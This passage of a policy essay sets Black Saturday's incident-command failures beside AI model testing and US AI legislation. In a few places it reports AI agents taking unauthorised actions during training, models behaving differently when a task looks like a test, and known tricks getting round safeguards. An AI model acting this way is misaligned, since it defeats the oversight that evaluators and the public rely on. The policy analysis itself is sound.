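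Donald Moynihan (2009) studied American emergencies involving many organisations and argued that the incident command system places a hierarchy on top of a network, whose members keep their own employers, habits and legal duties. The more varied the members were, the harder they were to coordinate, and trust between them often mattered as much as formal authority. The difficulty of coordinating varied members fits the system's origins among agencies that all fought fires. Firehouse's *Introduction to Incident Management System* describes the system's spread from wildfires to American city fire services in the 1980s, and then to hurricanes, a meningitis outbreak and the 2002 Winter Olympics. These examples show how widely people use the system, but not whether the emergencies would have gone worse without it.

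### Black Saturday

Victoria's fire agencies were using Australia's version of the system on 7 February 2009, when Melbourne reached 46.4°C and storm-force winds drove fires across the state. The fires killed 173 people. The state government appointed a Royal Commission, whose *Final Report* (Teague, McLeod and Pascoe, 2010) examined 15 of the 316 fires that crews attended.

The Country Fire Authority (CFA), which Parliament had created after the disasters of 1939 and 1944, was responsible for most of the countryside. The Department of Sustainability and Environment fought fires in state forests and parks. Their leaders shared a state control centre in Melbourne for the first time that summer. Staff overwhelmingly thought that the day would have gone far worse if they had been in separate buildings, and the commissioners agreed. But the agencies had not formed a true unified command. They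 still had different procedures and separate computer systems, and often did the same work twice.

The deadliest of the 2009 Victorian bushfires started at about 11.47 a.m. near Kilmore East, north of Melbourne, when a power line failed. It killed 119 people and destroyed 1,242 homes. The 2009 Victorian Bushfires Royal Commission's *The Kilmore East Fire* shows how control of the fire went wrong.

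Kilmore was one of 20 places where the agencies had planned to have a control centre ready for the most serious fires, known as level 3. Nobody had assigned a full team there, but the CFA's chief officer, Russell Rees, believed one was in position. The day before, the regional manager, Peter Creak, had emailed headquarters a list of available staff, including eight incident controllers, but the list did not show who would go to which centre. He thought senior managers understood from this that Kilmore was not ready, but at first they did not.

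Creak said his region did not have enough people to staff every centre in advance. That may have been true, but he did not ask for more, and headquarters could have asked why the list named no one for Kilmore. The region had the information and headquarters had the power to move people between regions, so either could have prevented the problem by checking with the other.

At 12.05 p.m. Creak told Gregory Murphy, the captain of the local brigade, that he would be in charge. Murphy took command an hour later. He had qualified only for level 2 fires and had never expected to run one of this size. He had no list of other people's qualifications, so he put some of them in jobs above their training. Meanwhile, a fully qualified controller was working in the planning unit. Creak didn't know this controller was there and sent for another from Mansfield, who arrived at 4.30 p.m. By then the fire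 had reached Humevale and Kinglake West.

A control centre at Kangaroo Ground, about 50 kilometres to the south, had a qualified controller, a deputy and supporting staff from the start, but it did not take control of the fire until 5.42 the next morning.

### Late warnings

The fire was beyond control within minutes, according to the Royal Commission, so a better commander would probably not have stopped it. The worst effect of the confusion was on warnings. Kissane's *Black Saturday* summarises the commission's interim report, which found that the CFA knew by mid-afternoon where the fire might spread but failed to warn people in time or name the towns in its path.

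The World Socialist Web Site (2009), a partisan outlet, reports that the usual rules barred Kangaroo Ground from issuing warnings because Kilmore had control. Such a rule has a sensible purpose, since two centres might give residents contradictory advice. But having two centres warn a town about an approaching fire is usually harmless, while having two commanders send orders to the same crew can endanger it. Landau's argument for overlapping safeguards is therefore much stronger for warnings than for command.

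Lawyers Weekly's *Responsibility failure for Victorian bushfires* (2009) reports the commission's finding that the Act governing the CFA gave nobody a clear duty to warn the public.

No one can say how many people earlier warnings would have saved. Many residents had no proper plan, and many people tend to wait until a fire is close before leaving. Some of the dead had prepared their homes and stayed to defend them. Nearly half of those who died were under 12, over 70, ill or disabled, and many of them would have needed extra time or help to get away.

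Perrow's theory explains only part of this. A bushfire on such a day is fast and hard to predict, but an empty control centre is an ordinary failure that a phone call could have revealed. Perrow drew the same distinction when he judged that the disasters at Bhopal and Chernobyl came from large, avoidable mistakes rather than the unexpected combinations his theory describes.

### Nobody in charge at the top

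Teague and his fellow commissioners found that no single agency or person was in charge of the whole emergency. Rees shared final responsibility with Ewan Waller, the environment department's chief fire officer, and Christine Nixon, the police commissioner, who was responsible for coordinating the agencies. Nixon went home at about 6 p.m. and later called this an error of judgement.

Kissane reports that Rees did not check the warnings for the Kilmore fire or speak to the controllers at the two centres managing it. According to New Matilda (2009), he did not look at maps predicting where the fires would go, and explained that he needed to keep an overview of the state. A state commander should avoid directing individual crews, but an overview should include knowing which local teams are struggling, because only someone at that level can send them a better controller or transfer control of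 the fire to another centre. The commissioners concluded that Rees and Waller should have done more to support local teams, and more about warnings and planning for the whole state.

Other decisions were too centralized. Requests for firefighting aircraft had to pass through three layers of authority before the state air desk could clear them, which delayed some flights. On the day of the fire and afterward, police ran more than 4,500 roadblocks, some of which turned firefighters away. New guidelines later let the incident controller delegate roadblock decisions and set out how police should use their discretion.

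Local performance varied widely. The teams that handled difficult fires well had always prepared well, trained properly and practised a lot, which supports the Berkeley researchers. The environment department tested candidates for controller against fixed criteria, while the CFA relied on nomination or approval. As a result, a controller from one agency couldn't be sure what a colleague from the other could do.

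### What the commission recommended

The commissioners considered merging the fire agencies but decided against it. They thought a merger could distract from the urgent work of improving operations and might weaken the environment department's expertise in forest fires. They also rejected the state government's view that better cooperation within the existing structure would be enough, because earlier attempts had been slow or incomplete.

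The proposed Fire Commissioner would control all level 3 fires but would not manage the agencies. The chief officers would hold standing delegations for these fires, so they could act without waiting for new authorisation, and would keep control of smaller fires. Command would be separate from employment, so a firefighter could keep the same employer, station and uniform while an officer from a different organisation directed the response.

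Other recommendations dealt with the failures at Kilmore. On the most dangerous days, designated centres in the areas at greatest risk would have a full team and a qualified controller by 10 a.m. Both agencies would use the same accreditation for controllers, and the most suitable person would run a fire, whichever agency was responsible for it. Every team would include someone who knew the area. In high-risk areas, aircraft would take off without waiting for a request.

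### What Victoria adopted

Parliament created the post of Fire Services Commissioner in 2010. CFA's *2009 Bushfires Royal Commission final report* says that one person was now clearly in charge of the state control centre and that a change in the law had clarified the chief officer's responsibility to issue warnings. A new computer system also let every incident controller send a warning to websites, broadcasters and the telephone information line at the same time.

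Eburn (2011) argued that the new arrangements still left command ambiguous, because there were no clear triggers for moving control from one person to another. If the only rule is that a senior officer may take over when necessary, a local controller may wait for help while the senior officer waits for a request. A document in the Royal Commission library of VFBV, the fire volunteers' association, described a related problem under the old system, in which the agencies lost time negotiating a strategy for each fire they fought together.

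Floods in 2010–11 also tested the state's emergency arrangements, and the Victorian Government's *Victorian Emergency Management Reform White Paper* (2012) called some of them ineffective. In July 2014 the state set up Emergency Management Victoria and replaced the fire commissioner with an Emergency Management Commissioner, who was also responsible for other kinds of disaster. Emergency Management Victoria's *Pre-season Update* (2015) set out common priorities and joint operating procedures for the agencies. One of these central procedures protected crews' right to refuse a plan from the centre by telling them to stop any action they judged too dangerous and consider another.

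Bushfire CRC (2014), a research centre, concluded from the evidence on Black Saturday that governments needed to do more than write new procedures and give people extra duties. Breakdowns in coordination are common in large emergencies, and procedures are of little use to teams that have never practised them.

The argument about who should employ the firefighters continued. SBS's *Vic fire services need overhaul* reports that Craig Lapsley, the emergency management commissioner, called the structure of Victoria's fire services the worst in the country. The state later reorganised the services, and *Annual Report 2024–25* (Blair, 2025) is Blair's last as the independent monitor of that reform. Victoria thus put one person in overall charge of major fires years before it settled who should employ the firefighters.

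### Whether later fires tested the changes

On Christmas Day 2015, a bushfire destroyed 116 houses at Wye River and Separation Creek on the Victorian coast. Nobody died, because residents and holidaymakers had left in time. In the much larger fires of 2019–20, five people died in Victoria. The Premier declared a state of disaster for the first time, a step the commissioners thought ministers should have considered on Black Saturday.

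These results are encouraging but don't isolate the effect of the new command structure. Between 2009 and 2015, Victoria also changed its advice on staying to defend a home, introduced telephone warnings and paid for better control centres. The fire at Wye River burned for six days before reaching the houses, while the Kilmore East fire reached Kinglake West in less than four hours. Many of the 2019–20 fires burned in remote forest, whereas the worst fires of 2009 struck settlements near Melbourne. A closer test would be a fast fire on Melbourne's edge on a day when the same controllers also had to manage several others.

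### Deciding in advance who decides

The commission's scheme divided decisions according to who would have the information and how quickly someone had to act.

| Decision | Who makes it | What the agencies settle beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Overall control of level 3 fires | Fire Commissioner, or a chief officer under a standing delegation | Who holds the power and which fires it covers |
| Control of smaller fires | Chief officers of the agencies | Which agency is responsible |
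| Who runs a particular fire | The agencies, choosing a competent controller from either | A common standard for qualifications |
| Sending the first aircraft to a high-risk area | Nobody has to approve it | The area and the level of danger |
| Placing full teams on the worst days | The agencies, under a common rule | The places, and a deadline of 10 a.m. |

Responsibility for the whole emergency moved to a higher level, together with the standards for people and equipment. Local teams kept control of individual fires, and crews still chose their tactics and could withdraw from danger. Under the rule on aircraft, neither level has to decide on the day whether to send them. Such a rule is probably the best answer to Perrow's dilemma where someone can define the conditions in advance, although it occasionally wastes a flight.

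A rule for replacing a failing local team is harder to write, because the team may be too busy to notice the failure and headquarters may be too far away to see it. Eburn's demand for clear triggers is most useful here. One possible trigger would automatically pass control to the nearest staffed centre if the designated one had no qualified controller within half an hour of a serious fire starting. Under that rule, Kangaroo Ground would have taken over at about 12.17 p.m., more than three hours before the fire reached Kinglake West. Its staff knew the country around Kilmore less well and had their own district to watch, so they would have needed Murphy's advice. But they would have had the authority to warn the towns to the south while people still had time to leave.

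## Testing AI models before and after release

A fire inspector examines a building that stands in one district and mostly endangers the people inside it and next door. In the wildfires that Baylis and Boomhower studied, the danger from an older house disappeared within about 40 metres. A company trains an AI model in a few data centres, but people can use it wherever the company offers it. The danger from a faulty model therefore does not fade with distance, and no town or state is large enough to contain it.

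Copies of a model also share its defects. A hundred hospitals with separate wiring may have a few fires in a bad year. But if all hundred use the same model, and someone finds a way to make it release patients' records, that person can try the same method on every hospital in one afternoon. England's defective guidance on walls spread one mistake to many buildings, but the buildings still differed from one another, whereas the hazard from a shared model is the same everywhere.

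Most of the people who understand this hazard work for the companies that create it. A council can hire a surveyor who knows as much about walls as the builder does, but a government that wants to test a frontier model has to compete with developers for experts. It also needs computing power and, in most countries, the developer's permission.

### Which arguments for local control still apply

Oates's argument for local control, that different places have different needs, is much weaker for rules on how companies build models. A warehouse town needs more fire engines than a farming district, but a model that could help someone make a biological weapon is about as dangerous to Ohio as to Oregon. The argument still applies to rules on how people use models. States have their own laws on schools, insurance and roads, and may reasonably want different limits on AI in those areas.

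Inspectors still need to be close to the company that develops a model, because the useful knowledge is in its training records and internal tests. Being based in a particular town doesn't help, since an official in Ohio knows no more about a model than one in Wales does. But an evaluator who works inside the company risks becoming too friendly with its staff, as Victoria's forest officers did with the millers.

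Local experiments with AI rules provide less evidence than local experiments with building rules did. A developer usually sells one version of a model across the United States, so it will often follow the strictest large state's rule everywhere. This protects people in states that have passed no law, but it also leaves no places without the rule for comparison and lets one state's voters raise costs for everyone else.

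Landau's case for overlapping checks is stronger for AI models, because a single missed defect reaches every user at once. But a few testers can provide this overlap. If a thorough test costs $2 million (an illustrative figure), fifty states would spend $100 million testing one model separately. Three testers using different methods would cost $6 million and would probably catch most of what the fifty would, because many of the fifty would miss the same defects.

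### Cihon, Maas and Kemp on centralising AI governance

Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, considered the choice between central and local control at the global level. They defined centralisation as the extent to which a single global institution coordinates, oversees or regulates a set of AI issues. They drew six considerations from the history of trade, climate and other international agreements, and events since 2020 are relevant to all six.

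A central body has more political power than several separate ones. For example, negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of breaking World Trade Organization (WTO) rules. Separate bodies can also work against one another, as when the treaty protecting the ozone layer encouraged countries to use hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases. No international AI body has acquired power comparable to the WTO's. The nearest equivalent is the European Commission's AI Office, which can act only on models that companies offer in the European Union.

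Central bodies also avoid duplicated work and make it cheaper to take part. Separate bodies each have to hire their own machine-learning experts, and campaign groups can't afford to attend meetings all over the world. Governments have set up testing institutes in London, Washington, Tokyo, Singapore and elsewhere, and these institutes now compete for the same few experts.

Central institutions, however, take a long time to create. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on tariff cuts. The round that began in 1986 involved 125 countries and took 91 months. Similarly, the European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021 but could not enforce its rules on general-purpose models until August 2026. Lawmakers had to add most of those rules later because the proposal predated ChatGPT.

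A central institution can be brittle as well as slow. Its mandate may not fit a new technology, and lobbyists have only one institution to win over. Cihon and colleagues accepted that scattered bodies are open to lobbying too, since powerful companies, unlike small charities, can send people to every meeting. But the work stops completely only if all the scattered bodies fail at once.

International bodies also have to choose between many members and strict rules. The Paris climate agreement has few binding duties because its negotiators wanted the United States to be able to join without a Senate vote. Governments have made the same choice for AI testing, with a network of institutes that includes the United States but cannot require anything of it.

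Cihon and colleagues thought the two remaining considerations, forum shopping and coordination, could favor either a central body or separate ones. Forum shopping means choosing the institution most likely to give a welcome answer. Canada and France proposed an international AI panel, and when it failed at the G7 in 2019, its supporters took it to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, where it became the Global Partnership on AI in 2020. The move saved the idea, but the partnership has no power over developers. Separate bodies may also learn to coordinate by themselves, although it took decades to bring trade treaties together in the WTO. Cihon and colleagues suggested watching whether AI bodies contradict one another, cooperate, and fill gaps without an order from above.

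They concluded that a badly designed central institution could be worse than fragmentation, and that governments should monitor the existing bodies before deciding. This is sensible, but it treats governance as a single job, when the case for centralizing differs from one function to another. Sharing experts and test results saves money quickly and needs little legal power, while stopping a dangerous release needs a great deal, and a body with that power will take years to create.

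### Who tests frontier models

An evaluation usually starts with a set of tasks, such as breaking into a mock computer network or answering questions about handling a virus. Testers run the model on each task, often several times and with access to tools such as a web browser, and score the results. They also try to get around its safeguards. In the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), the researcher Sayash Kapoor explains that older methods checked only the final result, such as whether an AI agent had booked the right flight. An agent can make a serious mistake and still reach the right result, so testers need to look at every step.

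Testing has to continue after release. A building's structure stays largely the same, but a developer can retrain a released model or connect it to new tools, and users discover tricks that no tester thought of. Some models also behave differently when a task looks like a test, which makes pre-release results less reliable.

| Tester | Legal power | Access | Money | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
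| Developers | Control over their own models | Complete | Their own | Reports on new models, largely in their own words |
| Outside evaluators | None, only a contract | What the developer allows | Fees, grants or donations | Varies with the contract |
| UK AISI | None to demand a model | By agreement, often before release | About $80 million a year | Some results, and its testing software |
| CAISSI | None to demand a model | By agreement | $10 million a year | Stopped in 2026 |
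| EU AI Office | Can demand documents and access, and the Commission can fine | By right, for models offered in the EU | Part of the Commission's budget | Must protect trade secrets |
| International network | None | Through its members | Its members' own | Reports on joint exercises |

Developers do most of the testing because they can examine a model while they are still training it. They also choose the tests, decide how much danger to accept and decide whether to release the model, as if a building's owner wrote the building code, inspected the building and signed the certificate.

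Outside evaluators such as METR, a non-profit that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, examine some models at the developer's invitation. The Associated Press reports that the large companies can limit these evaluators' access and stop using them. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators from outside organisations. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match this.

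An embedded evaluator works inside the company and can follow models that its staff use but the public does not yet have. This access is valuable because a model can do harm before its release. But the company still decides which evaluators to let in. The right to publish without permission, and protection against dismissal for an unwelcome finding, would do more for an evaluator's independence than working inside the company.

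The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and changed its name in 2025. Several leading developers let it test their models before release, although no British law requires them to. Other institutes can use its testing software, Inspect, for free.

The EU's AI Office has the most legal power. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test a general-purpose model itself or through experts it appoints, and order a company to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are of limited use without staff who can interpret the documents and test results, and the Commission has to compete with other employers to hire them. In 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of outside help with evaluations.

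The government institutes formed an international network in San Francisco in November 2024, with ten founding members including the United States, the United Kingdom, the EU, Japan, Singapore and Kenya. It has since been renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It works like a mutual aid agreement between fire services. Members lend one another methods and staff time, and any of them can decline to help.

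### Joint tests and different results

The American and British institutes tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet together before its release in October 2024. Each ran its own hacking exercises and compared the model with the best earlier model it had tested. The American institute used public exercises, and the new model solved 32.5% of them and the earlier one 35%. The British institute used both public and private exercises. At the level it called "apprentice", the new model solved 36% and the earlier one 29%.

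The new model did slightly worse at hacking than its best predecessor in the American institute's tests, but better in the British institute's. Neither institute made a mistake. They used different exercises, and a gap of 2.5 percentage points is a single exercise in a set of 40. The disagreement was useful because it showed how little confidence a small difference deserves, which nobody would have known from one institute's results.

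The two institutes did agree on a more important point. Both found that publicly known tricks could get round the model's safeguards.

In an early joint exercise, the network's American, British and Singaporean institutes tested one of Meta's Llama models and found that small differences in method could change the scores. The network's members have since worked on common methods, which make results easier to compare but also make it more likely that every institute will overlook the same danger. A reasonable compromise is for the institutes to agree on how to describe a test and report its result, as fire services agreed on a hose thread, while each keeps some tasks that the others have not seen.

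UK AISI, CAISSI and the hired evaluators all need the developer's consent to test a model, so a company that withdraws consent shuts out all of them. Giving them different tasks doesn't fix this. Of the testers in the table, only the EU's AI Office could still insist on access.

### CAISSI's difficulties in 2026

CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is part of the U.S. Commerce Department. According to the Associated Press, it receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, although most of the leading developers are in the United States. In April 2026 its new director lost his job within days of being hired. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the center's parent institute has also served as its acting director since then. The center stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems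 performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why. OpenAI urged policymakers to give the center more money and support.

A company at the threshold for the strictest duties in the main federal bill would spend at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. CAISSI would have $30 million over the same period, or 0.3% as much, to examine every such company. In June 2026, two members of Congress published a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have given the center a basis in law and $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). That would still have been small compared with the developers' spending, but larger than the British budget.

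The center is also reportedly moving closer to the White House. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials there to report to Michael Kratsios, who directs White House science policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, the Commerce Secretary had reportedly invited both men to help manage the center. The Associated Press, citing two anonymous former officials, describes a looser arrangement in which CAISSI officials report informally to a White House office.

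Critics fear that the center might soften or hide its findings to suit the technology industry. President Trump has repeatedly rejected further regulation and in September asked AI companies for "tremendous self-policing". His new Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates AI policy across government, reports to him and his chief of staff, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force*. Senator Mark Warner welcomed the choice of Jay Clayton, the intelligence director, to lead it, but said nobody knew whether the role would include reviewing advanced models. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal institute, thinks treating model safety as a national security issue encourages secrecy and neglects consumers' rights and privacy.

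There is a serious case for the move. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring CAISI's leaders closer to where the government makes AI decisions. Others told the Associated Press that the move could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. The Grenfell inquiry found that a junior official knew about serious risks and did not tell his superiors. Serious risks are less likely to go unreported if testers have direct access to senior decision-makers.

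But the same British department kept the results of its 2001 fire test confidential, so councils and builders could not act on them when the government did not. Being close to the White House helps CAISSI only if the people there want to hear bad news, and publication protects the public if they don't. The halt in publication is therefore more worrying than the reporting line. A law could let the center report to the White House and still require it to publish a summary of each evaluation within a fixed time, with secret details removed.

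Cihon and colleagues' point about brittleness applies here. The United States put its government testing of frontier models largely in one small office, and a change of director and policy was enough to stop that office from publishing results. Americans could still read results from UK AISI and private evaluators, which supports keeping several testers in several countries. But foreign testing is a weak substitute for domestic testing, because a British institute has no duty to test for what worries Americans most.

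### State laws and the order of December 2025

With no federal law on frontier models, several states wrote their own. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that covers their use of outside assessors, but it does not require an audit. Illinois's SB 315 added a requirement for independent audits, and New York passed a frontier model law called the RAISE Act.

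These laws resemble one another, which bears on Cihon and colleagues' question of whether separate bodies can coordinate by themselves. California's law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (individual calculations), and Utah's proposed HB 286 used the same threshold. The federal drafters then borrowed from the states. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites lawyers at DLA Piper who thought the Act's provisions drew on the laws of California, New York and Illinois. Lawmakers working separately had agreed on much of a common standard within about a year, far faster than the fire chiefs standardized hose threads, though the lawmakers' task was easier because it did not require replacing equipment such as 11,000 hydrants.

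The federal government has tried to limit state AI laws. A 2025 budget bill included a ten-year ban on them, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365. The order directed the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court and barred states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal broadband fund, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

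An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself. Preemption, in which a national law displaces state or local law on the same matter, normally needs an act of Congress or a rule that Congress has authorised. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, has made this argument against the order and against a statement the Federal Trade Commission proposed in July 2026, which claimed that federal rules could override laws like Colorado's.

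Money and lawsuits can lead states to change their laws even without preemption. Colorado's governor signed a milder replacement for the state's AI Act in May 2026, before any court had ruled on challenges from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI. EPIC said the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits probably influenced the timing, but Colorado's politicians had disagreed about the original Act for years.

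A letter from the White House may have been enough to stop Utah's HB 286. The bill would have made the largest developers publish safety plans and report incidents, and would have let whistleblowers sue. It passed a House committee without dissent. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the Senate. The sponsor, Doug Fiefia, was a Republican, like the president. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that he later beat a sitting state senator in the party's primary.

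### From the June draft to the FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote the 269-page draft of June 2026. For three years, it would have stopped states from regulating how companies develop AI models, but not how people use them. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) also reports that licensed auditors would have checked the largest developers every six months.

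Regulating development separately from use fits the economics fairly well, since how a model is built affects every state, while its use in a school affects mainly that school. But some dangers are much easier to remove during development, and a state that could regulate only use might have to ban a product because it could not require a safer one.

Two trade groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the draft. MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* reports that it was opposed by the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, and by Americans for Responsible Innovation, whose president called state lawmakers "a backstop" while Congress had stalled. One safety group thought the plan did too little about advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption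 of state laws* (2026).

The draft was then split into separate bills. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) explains that a single bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees. The safety rules went into the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July, which divides developers into three tiers. Developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below it.

| Developer | Threshold | Main testing duties |
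|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on capabilities and risks with each new model |
| Large frontier | Also revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework, register, and have a yearly independent audit |
| Very large frontier | Also revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending over three years | Keep a licensed verifier, with access to unredacted records at any time |

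A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the detailed rules and license the verifiers. An auditor checks whether the company has followed its own framework, while a verifier judges whether the framework and the precautions are good enough, which the bill defines as making a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means the risk that a single incident of certain kinds will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The company could pass the audit and still fail the verifier's assessment, much as Yelland's mill had a dug-out that nobody could safely use.

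If a verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model for 45 days on a preliminary finding, or for a renewable 90 days on a full one. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day for each violation. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

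The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary restrict a model that is still in development or used only inside the company, which no American government tester can now reach. Only the Secretary would hold this power, and according to the summary, no federal official could restrict a model on the same grounds by any other means. State attorneys general could sue a developer for breaching its duties on transparency and verification, but they could not stop the model if the Secretary chose not to. By contrast, England's cladding Bill lets either a council or a national agency go to a tribunal if a building owner does nothing.

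### Would paid verifiers be strict enough?

Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* bill (2026), the developer would choose and pay its verifier, which recreates the problem of England's private building inspectors. To guard against this, verifiers would have to disclose their funding sources and show that they are independent of the AI industry. The Under Secretary would revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved turned out to lack acceptable precautions, unless the verifier showed that it had reported the defect and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the developer had ignored it.

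This gives a verifier a good reason to report what it finds, which England's inspectors lacked. It may also encourage verifiers to protect themselves by listing every conceivable defect, and a real warning could get lost in a 400-page report. The penalty would also come late, since a verifier could collect fees for years before a model it had checked caused trouble.

Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification and so has an interest in the bill, argues that competing verifiers would improve their methods faster than Congress could improve any test written into law. Competition could well produce more varied tests, which are needed when many people use the same model and are exposed to the same defects. It would also let a developer choose a lenient verifier. Congress could keep the variety and largely prevent this by letting the Under Secretary assign verifiers to companies,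 which would pay for them through a common fund.

A less obvious weakness is that the Under Secretary could raise the amount of computing power that brings a model under the Act but could not lower it. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power, so a future model could be as dangerous as today's largest and still fall below the threshold. Congress would have to pass another law to include it.

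### The argument over preemption

As introduced, Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk from frontier AI, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. It targeted the laws of California, New York and Illinois. States would keep their general laws, rules on the use of AI, protections for children and control over their own purchasing. The June draft had a three-year limit, but the summary mentions no expiry date.

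The industry's main argument is that companies need one rulebook. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster use of AI, and the estimate depends on the association's own assumptions. It also concerns state AI laws in general, while the FRONTIER Act would affect only a few existing ones. The association counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025 alone.

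The industry's examples have the same problem. At a debate on 1 December, Matt Schruers, the association's president, mentioned laws that require websites to verify users' ages while restricting the information needed to do it. That conflict is real, but it concerns children's use of online services, which the bill leaves to the states. He also argued that inconsistent laws hurt small businesses most, but few small businesses train models with 10²⁶ operations. His concern about differing definitions is more relevant, because two states that define "frontier model" or "incident" differently could make a developer do the same work twice without improving safety.

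Arguing for the states, Fiefia told the debate that they are "laboratories of democracy" and had acted because Congress had not. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) quotes his objection to a three-year freeze: "Three years is a lifetime in AI." In June he and 202 other state lawmakers, from 42 states, signed a letter against the freeze, warning that companies would use it in court to attack other state laws. Yet Fiefia also said the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines, and much of his Utah bill covered those risks. His position makes sense if a state should act until Congress does, but then a good federal law ought to replace at least part of the state's.

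Alan Butler, EPIC's director, wanted Congress to find the strongest state protections and match them in national law. Ordinary legal rules could then settle any direct conflict between state and federal requirements. The states could keep working in the meantime, which addresses the complaint about delay. But companies would have less certainty, because courts would decide each conflict separately and might take years.

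### Turning the bill into a floor

On 19 November 2026 Trahan published a new outline that replaced Section 9 with "floor preemption". The federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. As in the earlier example of two districts, a floor allows more protection for those who want it, and it would let states respond to a danger before Congress had noticed it.

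The comparison is imperfect because a town that buys extra fire engines pays for them itself, while a state that requires extra tests of a model puts much of the cost on a developer and its customers elsewhere. A floor would also leave some of the variation between states that companies complain about, since they would have to meet the strictest state's version of each rule, and possibly several rules that differ without any being stricter.

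Somebody would have to decide what "more protective" means. If federal law required a yearly audit by a licensed firm, and a state required one every six months by an unlicensed firm, the state's audits would be more frequent but perhaps less expert. A court could reasonably decide either way, and the developer might have to pay for both kinds of audit until it ruled.

Congress could avoid many of these disputes by treating the parts of the bill differently. Definitions and report formats resemble hose threads, where uniformity matters more than quality. A single national version would save money without making anyone less safe. Rules on how often a model must be tested, how many testers must examine it and how dangerous it may be resemble building standards, where a state can add to a minimum. Requiring states to accept a federal audit as part of their own would remove most of the remaining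 duplication.

### The bill in December 2026

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no action on the FRONTIER Act by September beyond its referral to two House committees in July. Obernolte told a conference that month that he hoped for a hearing in November and thought the separate bills could come back together for a vote in December.

The elections of 3 November then gave Democrats majorities in both chambers, starting in January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to her changes. Besides the floor, her version would widen incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when a company uses AI systems to help build new ones with little human involvement. She had not released the full text by the end of November.

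Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027 will lapse and must be reintroduced. Democrats will hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. That is enough to pass a bill in the House, but most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, and overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. The White House asked in March for a "minimally burdensome national standard", so a federal minimum standard that protects stricter state laws may well need Republican votes that Trahan does not yet have. None of the speakers at the December debate expected a comprehensive law within a year.

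The states are likely to act first. Democrats gained full control of six more state governments in November, and Fiefia, who is heading to Utah's Senate, plans to reintroduce his proposal in the coming session. If Utah passes it, Trahan's floor would preserve any part that went beyond federal law, while Section 9 as introduced would override the main duties it places on developers.

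## Reporting and responding to AI incidents

The clearest evidence of an AI incident is often in the developer's own records, whereas neighbours can usually see smoke from a burning house. The developer may therefore be the first to know and can delay telling others. Between July and October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases of AI agents taking unauthorised actions during training or testing, according to *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar opinion article by an executive of the security firm Mitiga. About half affected someone outside the company. The executive's own count is over 80, which suggests the total depends heavily on what counts as one case.

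### Who controls each step

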